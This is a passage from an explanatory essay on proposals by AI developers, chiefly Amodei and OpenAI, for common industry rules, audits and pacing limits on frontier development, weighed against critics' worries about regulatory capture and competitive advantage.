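Developers' calls for common rules follow from the same concern about rivals. Amodei's September essay proposed three steps: evaluators inside every leading company, coordination among companies in democracies, and then coordination between governments, including authoritarian ones. The second step may need a waiver from antitrust law. In November he outlined legislation with five parts:

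- companies would have to assess the risks of their models
- outsiders would test and audit them
- evaluators would work inside the companies
- speed limits would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without human guidance
- government would help to pace the most advanced development

Anthropic has adopted a small version of the speed limit on its own. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research to make later models more capable.

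OpenAI made its own proposal on the day Amodei's second essay appeared. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and raise each limit only after showing that they have adequate safeguards. They argued that shared rules would keep cautious companies from falling behind. But as Constantin points out, they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The chemical industry's voluntary code had the same gaps, and it failed.

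Critics suspect the companies' motives. Amodei acknowledged in September that Anthropic's support for regulation had brought accusations of regulatory capture, meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control. He also wrote that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A critic would expect a leading company to want this, since it would keep its lead if everyone slowed down equally.

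Karpf objects for a different reason. He doesn't think the leading company, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, should decide how fast the whole industry moves. He does agree with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom and that regulation can change those incentives.

Whether the plan would favor Anthropic depends on which part of it a legislature adopts. Audits and risk assessments tend to protect large companies, because a $5 million audit is trivial for a developer with $50 billion in revenue but crippling for one with $20 million. A waiting period that applies only to models that advance the frontier hurts the leader, because followers can catch up during the delay. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and wants companies to stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness even when they comply with the rules. A company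 seeking protection from competitors and lawsuits would normally ask lawmakers to block stricter state laws and to shield companies that comply from liability.

A legislature could answer much of Karpf's objection by adopting the useful parts of the plan and having a public agency set the waiting period and choose the auditors. The leading company would still benefit if its rivals had to slow down, but it would no longer decide when they could speed up again.
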